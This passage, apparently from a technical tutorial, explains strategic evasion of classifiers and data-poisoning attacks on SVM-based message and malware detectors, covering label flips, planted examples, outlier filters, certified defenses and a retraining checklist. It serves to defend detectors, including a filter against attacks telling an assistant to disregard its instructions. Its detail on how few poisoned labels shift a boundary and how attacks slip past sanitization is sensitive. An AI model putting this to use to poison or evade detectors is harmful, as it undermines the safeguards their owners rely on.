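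Adaptation can therefore make a set of classifiers either simpler or more complex. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct a set whose VC dimension falls from infinity to zero because the classifiers differ only in small flagged circles, which all vanish when people adapt. In another of their examples, small pass circles grow until they overlap, and the VC dimension rises from 1 to roughly the number of features.

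### Learning from people who have already adapted

The methods above need people's original features, but the owner of a running detector sees only what people send. Shen and colleagues study this case with linear classifiers. People arrive one at a time, see the current classifier and send their features, which they may have changed. The learner classifies each person, then finds out the person's true label and may update the classifier.

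Anyone who adapted is exactly on the boundary, so attackers and honest people end up in the same place. The learner now knows their labels, so it can separate them again by leaving honest people where they are and moving each attacker on the boundary back by $a$, the farthest from it they could have started. Shen and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the classifier changes, these estimated positions remain separable if the original features were.

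After each person, the first method finds the widest gap between all the estimated positions. The second makes a small correction instead, which takes less computation. The third generalises the *strategic perceptron*, an earlier method by Ahmadi and colleagues.

The number of mistakes has a limit if the original classes are separable. Let $d$ be the gap on each side of the best boundary, and let $D$ be half the greatest distance between two people's original features, plus $a$. In the Euclidean norm, the first method makes at most

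$$\frac{\ln(D/d)}{\ln(1/\kappa)} \quad \text{mistakes, where} \quad \kappa^2 = \max\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{4D^2},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $D = 5$ and $d = 1$, that is 320 mistakes. Halving the gap raises it to about 1,840.

If the gap on each side is wider than $a$, only a limited number of people will ever change their features under the first two methods. The perceptron can keep making people adapt forever, even after it stops making mistakes. In tests on data from a lending platform and on synthetic data, the first method generally had the fewest mistakes, the fewest changes and the widest gap.

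A detector may not meet the conditions for these guarantees. The seven messages, for instance, aren't separable. The proof for the first method also excludes the sum and maximum norms. And the learner has to find out every true label, but the owner of a message filter may never discover that a message that got through was an attack.

### Publishing only part of the classifier

Hikri and Rosenfeld let the owner publish a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. They assume that people are cautious and change their features only if every classifier in the set will then pass them.

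Suppose the message filter's real limit is 2 items, but the owner says only that it is between 1 and 3. With $a = 2$, a sender with four items would remove two if the limit were known. Now the sender would have to remove three to be certain of passing, and so gives up. The effective limit falls from 4 to 3, as it would if $a$ were 1. But a customer with two items, who would have passed anyway, now removes one to be safe.

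Hiding only the limit can discourage adaptation, but Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that it can't raise the highest accuracy the owner could reach. Hiding the weights can raise that maximum. If the owner publishes three possible linear classifiers, people have to satisfy all three, so the effective boundary has corners even though the real classifier is linear.

On synthetic data, a classifier trained with the ordinary hinge loss was 62.9% accurate once people adapted to it. Training with the strategic hinge raised this to 88.4%. Publishing two possible classifiers gave 94.5%, and three gave 99.2%. The data suited the method unusually well, because Hikri and Rosenfeld generated the labels by combining linear rules in much the same way as the published classifiers combine.

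Another experiment used real employment records from Alabama with simulated responses, and allowed the owner to publish a range for each weight. Wider ranges improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which the method did not use the extra width. The method worked much better than training for full disclosure and hiding the weights afterwards, which quickly reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than chance on this balanced data. But the features included age, schooling and marital status, and the simulated people could change any of them by up to a third of that feature's range, so the experiment tests the training method but not how applicants would behave.

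Secrecy is a doubtful defence for a message filter because attackers may not be cautious. Someone who can send a thousand messages for free doesn't need a guarantee that any one of them will pass, so they can try the version that the most lenient classifier would accept. Hikri and Rosenfeld say that their model suits people who would rather do more to be certain of passing than rely on favourable odds. This description more likely fits an honest customer, or an attacker who would lose a valuable account after one failed attempt.

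### When costs or responses differ from the model

The shift in the threshold is only as accurate as the owner's estimate of $a$. The message filter has a limit of 1 because the owner assumed that $a = 2$. If people will remove three items, attacks with four items get through. If they will remove only one, the filter flags honest customers with three items. Hikri and Rosenfeld cite research on unknown and personal costs, but in their own method they assume, as Shen and colleagues do, that the owner knows the cost.

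The guarantee for the shifted threshold also requires everyone to have the same $a$. Suppose honest customers' messages contain up to three items and attackers' messages contain at least five. If both groups are willing to remove up to three items, a limit of 1 separates them perfectly. If honest customers are willing to remove only one, no limit works, because stopping every attack requires a limit of 1 or less and passing every honest message requires 2 or more. This case may be common, since attackers often gain more from passing than customers do.

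Many honest users don't know that a filter exists and won't adapt to it, so a stricter threshold raises more false alarms among them. It is safer to assume that $a_H = 0$, which gives only attackers a budget. The owner can relax this assumption if customers are told why their message was flagged and can try again.

People who do respond may misjudge the boundary. A customer who thinks the limit is 2 when it is 1 changes too little and still gets flagged, while a nervous one removes more than necessary. Such errors also undermine the method of Shen and colleagues, which treats features lying exactly on the boundary as a sign of possible adaptation.

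Another assumption of the model is that an edited attack is still an attack. But if an attack works only because of a phrase telling the assistant to disregard its instructions, removing that phrase makes it harmless, and passing it is correct.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call for tests on real people, and a filter's owner can run a simple one using its logs. If people respond as the model predicts, unusually many messages will lie just on the passing side of the boundary, and the flagged side will be nearly empty up to a distance of about $a$. The width of the empty band is therefore an estimate of $a$. The owner can check whether the gap was already there by comparing the distances with those of messages sent before the filter was introduced. Checking a sample of the messages at the boundary would then show whether attackers or honest customers had adapted.

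## Keeping retraining data from moving the boundary

A detector goes out of date as senders change what they write, so its owner retrains it on recent inputs, some of which come from attackers. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out that an attacker usually can't alter an existing training database but can contribute new data, for example through the repositories and decoy systems that collect malware for training.

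The labels matter as much as the inputs. Cuan and colleagues retrained their PDF detector on forged files labelled malicious. The same files labelled benign would have pushed the boundary the other way. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes an experiment on how this could happen by accident. An independent classifier labels the new training data and mislabels a share $\tau$ of the evasive malware as benign. With $\tau = 0$, retraining amounts to adversarial training, and with $\tau = 1$ it is the worst possible poisoning. In this setting, an attacker can poison the data without access to the labels by using a file that evades the classifier assigning them.

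### How one wrong label shifts the threshold

Suppose a filter has one feature, the number of counted items in a message, and flags messages with positive scores. Its training set has benign messages with 0, 1 and 2 items and attacks with 6, 7 and 8. The SVM puts the threshold at 4, halfway between the messages with 2 and 6 items. These two are the only support vectors, each with $\alpha = 0.125$, so the other four messages don't affect the boundary. Now suppose an attack with 5 items enters the training set labeled "benign".

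| Training set | Threshold, $C = 0.2$ | Threshold, $C = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Six correct messages | 4 | 4 |
| Plus one attack with 5 items, labelled benign | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With $C = 10$, the SVM fits every label by placing the boundary between 5 and 6. The wrongly labelled message gets $\alpha = 2$, and attacks with five items now pass. With $C = 0.2$, that message's $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.2, which is too small to move the boundary past it, so the filter still flags attacks with five items.

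The cap applies to each example separately, so a second copy of the wrong message moves the threshold above 5.3 even with $C = 0.2$, and five-item attacks pass.

The cap on $\alpha$ also doesn't by itself limit how far an example can move the weights of a linear SVM, because the example adds $\alpha$ times its features to them. If the wrongly labelled message has 100 items instead of five, the best solution for every value of $C$ is a weight of zero and an offset of −1, so the filter passes everything. The message's $\alpha$ is then less than a fifth of the cap. If the filter counts at most ten items per message, the same message moves the threshold only from 4 to 4.5 with $C = 0.2$. A Gaussian kernel has such a limit built in, because the similarity never exceeds 1, so an example's own term in the score never exceeds $C$.

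### Measured damage from planted examples and flipped labels

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs with $C = 1$ on only 100 images each to separate pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Their simulated attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and could add an image with any label. A gradient search adjusted the image to raise the hinge loss on separate validation images. In the runs they show, a single added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They had to limit how far the search could move the image, because with a linear kernel the possible damage keeps growing as the image moves away from the data.

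Those runs exaggerate the usual effect of one example. In the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues, which reports repeated runs on random training sets, an attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to cause an error of 15–20%. One image is also about 1% of such a small training set, while one message is 0.02% of Mirror's corpus.

An attacker who can't add inputs may still be able to change labels, for instance through an ordinary account on a spam filter that learns from its users' reports. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao and others, 2012) describes a way to choose the most damaging labels to change. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2015) improves that method and adds others. On artificial data with a curved boundary, changing 20 of 200 labels raised a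 Gaussian SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

The next tests used five real datasets with 500 training examples each. With 20% of the labels changed, the chosen flips raised the error close to 50%, the same as guessing, while random flips hardly raised it to 30%. Flipping the labels furthest from the boundary worked fairly well against linear SVMs but not against Gaussian ones, as one would expect from the 100-item message. But the Gaussian kernel gave no general protection, because carefully chosen flips can bend a curved boundary. All these attackers knew the whole training set, so the error rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of real attacks.

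A *targeted* attack changes the decision on one particular input and leaves overall accuracy almost intact. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest training labels an attacker would have to change to do this. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they calculated upper and lower bounds on 15 datasets. The average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. For one image of a 0, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough for some linear classifier to classify it as a 4.

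An actual training run may not produce that classifier. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had found for each digit and retrained, they got the desired decision only 17% of the time. On posts from a hate-speech dataset, the upper bound averaged 11% of the labels and the success rate was 61%. The lower bounds are not very reassuring either, since they averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets.

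### Checking where the data came from

The most direct defence is to limit how much any one person can contribute. If the owner accepts at most five examples from each account, an attacker needs 30 accounts to place 150 examples in a training set of 5,000, or 3%. The limit's effectiveness depends on how well the owner can recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

The owner should record who sent each example, who or what labelled it, and when. A sender's own report that a message was harmless is weak evidence. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov note that an attacker who doesn't control the labels has to craft inputs that also mislead the labeller, which makes poisoning harder. The old detector shouldn't label data for its successor either, because it would label every attack that evaded it as benign.

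Some owners choose retraining data with a *drift detector*, which picks out inputs unlike the earlier data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests attacks on drift detectors together with malware classifiers and reports that in some cases attacks that work on the classifier work poorly on the drift detector. This hinders attackers, but the drift detector is also a learned model, so it needs its own poisoning test.

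### Making the SVM less sensitive to wrong labels

The hinge loss keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side. At the original threshold of 4, the 100-item message has a loss of 49. A *ramp loss* stops growing at a chosen level, such as 2:

$$\min\bigl(2,\ \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))\bigr).$$

With the ramp loss and $C = 0.2$, the 100-item message leaves the threshold at 4. The five-item message has a loss of 1.5 there, so the cap doesn't reduce its influence on the threshold. The ramp loss also makes training non-convex, and it limits the influence of a correctly labelled new attack that lies far on the benign side, just as it would for a mislabelled example.

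Another approach accounts for wrong labels during training. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes LN-SVM, which assumes that every label has the same probability $\mu$ of being wrong, independently of the others, although an attacker doesn't choose labels independently or at random. Under this assumption, label errors multiply the expected product of two examples' labels by $(1-2\mu)^2$. LN-SVM multiplies the kernel values between different examples by this factor, which is 0.64 for $\mu = 0.1$, and leaves each example's kernel value with itself unchanged. As a result, more examples become support vectors, and the boundary depends less on a few of them.

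Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, present FLORAL, a method that trains a kernel SVM against deliberately chosen label flips. In every round, FLORAL takes the examples with the largest $\alpha$, flips the labels of a random subset and takes one training step on the result. They compare it with LN-SVM and two methods that clean the data first. Curie uses clustering to find and remove suspicious examples, and LS-SVM changes labels that disagree with those of neighbouring examples. The table shows the final accuracy on artificial data with two curved classes.

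| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 15% wrong | 20% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 96.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 71.7% |
| LN-SVM | 94.0% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 75.8% | 69.3% |
| Curie | 94.1% | 90.7% | 85.8% | 76.3% | 69.7% |
| LS-SVM | 88.1% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| FLORAL | 96.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

FLORAL is clearly ahead once 15% or more of the labels are wrong, but at 10% it only ties with Curie. On film reviews with 40% wrong labels, it scored 86.4% against 85.8% for an ordinary SVM. The other three methods hardly improved on the ordinary SVM in the table, except for Curie at 15%, even though Bal and colleagues had tuned them to the true share of wrong labels, which an owner wouldn't know. Their losses on clean data matter more to an owner who retrains every month and is rarely attacked. Relabelling alone lowered accuracy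 on clean data by almost nine points.

### When removing outliers works

The usual filter discards training examples that lie too far from the centre of their class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage an attacker can still do after such a filter. Suppose the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones. For any fixed weights $w$, the average loss of the trained SVM on clean data is at most about

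$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{clean}} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\ \text{allowed}} \ell(w; x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the hinge loss and "allowed" means that the filter would accept the example. The reason is that training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so this total can't be higher than it would be with $w$.

For example, suppose the average clean loss is 0.02, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and the largest loss the filter allows is 3. The bound is then $0.02 + 0.03 \times 3 = 0.11$. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most about 11%. If the filter allows a loss of 30, the bound is 0.92, which is practically useless.

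Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. With 30% poisoned data, they certified an error of at most 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and at most 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. On film reviews, only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, for 25,000 training examples, which gives an attacker many ways to make poisoned data that passes the filter. Mirror has a similar ratio of features to examples.

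The guarantee assumes that the training set is large enough to represent new data and that the filter doesn't remove honest examples the SVM needs. Calculating it also requires a clean dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a running detector.

A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this, 30% poisoned data moved the centres far enough to raise the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. They could still certify the digits and the photographs with up to 5% poison. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers building the filter from an initial clean set that the attacker can't alter. This protects the centres, but the filter rejects more and more legitimate messages as ordinary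 traffic changes.

Outlier removal fails when the poison doesn't look unusual. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that attackers can defeat these filters by placing their examples close together. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, tested attacks designed to evade several such filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

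The filter can also discard the kinds of honest examples that the detector lacks. In the seven-message example, the filter removes the newsletter first because it is the benign message furthest from the benign centre, at a distance of 2.83. An attack with the same two counts and a false benign label would look identical to the filter, and only someone who reads the messages can tell them apart. Repeated filtering makes the loss worse: if the owner removes 5% of the stored examples at each of ten retrainings, only 60% of the original set is left, and rare languages and topics will have lost the most. Sending outliers to a reviewer is safer than deleting them.

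A filter can look for disagreement instead of distance. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested an ensemble that caught up to 95.6% of poisoning attempts and kept most legitimate data. Even at that rate, 44 of every 1,000 poisoned files would get through. Their detector was LightGBM, so an SVM's owner would have to repeat the test.

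### Guarantees for individual decisions

Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss, but a detector's owner may want to know whether poisoning could change one important decision. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) starts from the equations that determine an SVM's $\alpha$ values. It limits how far the attacker can move each kernel value, then searches for the lowest margin that the retrained SVM could give a particular test input. If that margin is above zero, no allowed poisoning changes the decision. The limits deliberately allow more movement than the attacker may be able to cause, so failing to certify a decision doesn't mean that an attack exists.

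*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes that uncertainty by modelling the whole gradient-based training process, but the method takes a lot of computation and has so far worked only for small linear models. It cannot yet handle a detector with thousands of features.

### A procedure for retraining

1. Before collecting new data, the owner freezes a test set and never trains on it, using hashes to keep copies out as Corll does. It should contain known attacks, ordinary messages and rare but honest ones, with a separate error rate for each group. Because a frozen set ages, the owner adds a new dated set at each retraining and keeps the old ones.

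2. New examples wait until the owner has applied the limit per source and checked the labels that matter most. After a trial run, a reviewer can start with the examples that have the largest $\alpha$. For a linear SVM, it is better to rank them by $\alpha$ times the length of the feature vector, which would have put the 100-item message at the top in spite of its small $\alpha$.

3. The owner trains the candidate with the same features and the same $C$ as the old detector, so that any difference comes from the data, and sets both thresholds to the same false-positive rate.

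4. The owner compares the two boundaries. For linear SVMs, the angle between the old and new weights is a useful warning sign, and one of the attacks tested by Xiao and colleagues tries to make it as large as possible. The angle doesn't reveal a parallel shift, such as the move from $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ to $x_1 + x_2 = 4.5$ in the seven-message example, so the owner has to compare the offsets too. For kernel SVMs, the scores on the frozen set take the place of both.

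5. The owner reads the messages on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose the candidate misses ten attacks that the old detector caught and catches two that it missed. On 248 attacks, recall falls by 3.2 points, which could pass for noise between two separate test sets. But if the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. Retraining without each source in turn then shows which one caused the change.

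6. The owner also compares the candidate with the first approved version. Twelve retrainings that each raise the threshold by 0.1 may all look harmless, but together they move it by 1.2.

A targeted attack can pass most of these checks because it barely changes the error rates. The frozen set should therefore include attacks that the detector must catch, and the owner should reject a candidate if it misses any that the old detector flagged.

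An accepted candidate first runs alongside the old detector on live traffic, while the old one still makes the decisions. Before the switch, the owner sets the conditions for reverting, while there is no pressure to keep the new version. It is reasonable to revert if a listed attack gets through, the false-positive rate for any honest group exceeds its limit, or reviewers find more attacks than before in a random sample of passed messages.

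Reverting means restoring the old weights and threshold, along with the vocabulary and word statistics used to turn text into features, since retraining may have changed those too. The owner also has to remove the suspect examples from the stored training data, or the next retraining will move the boundary again.
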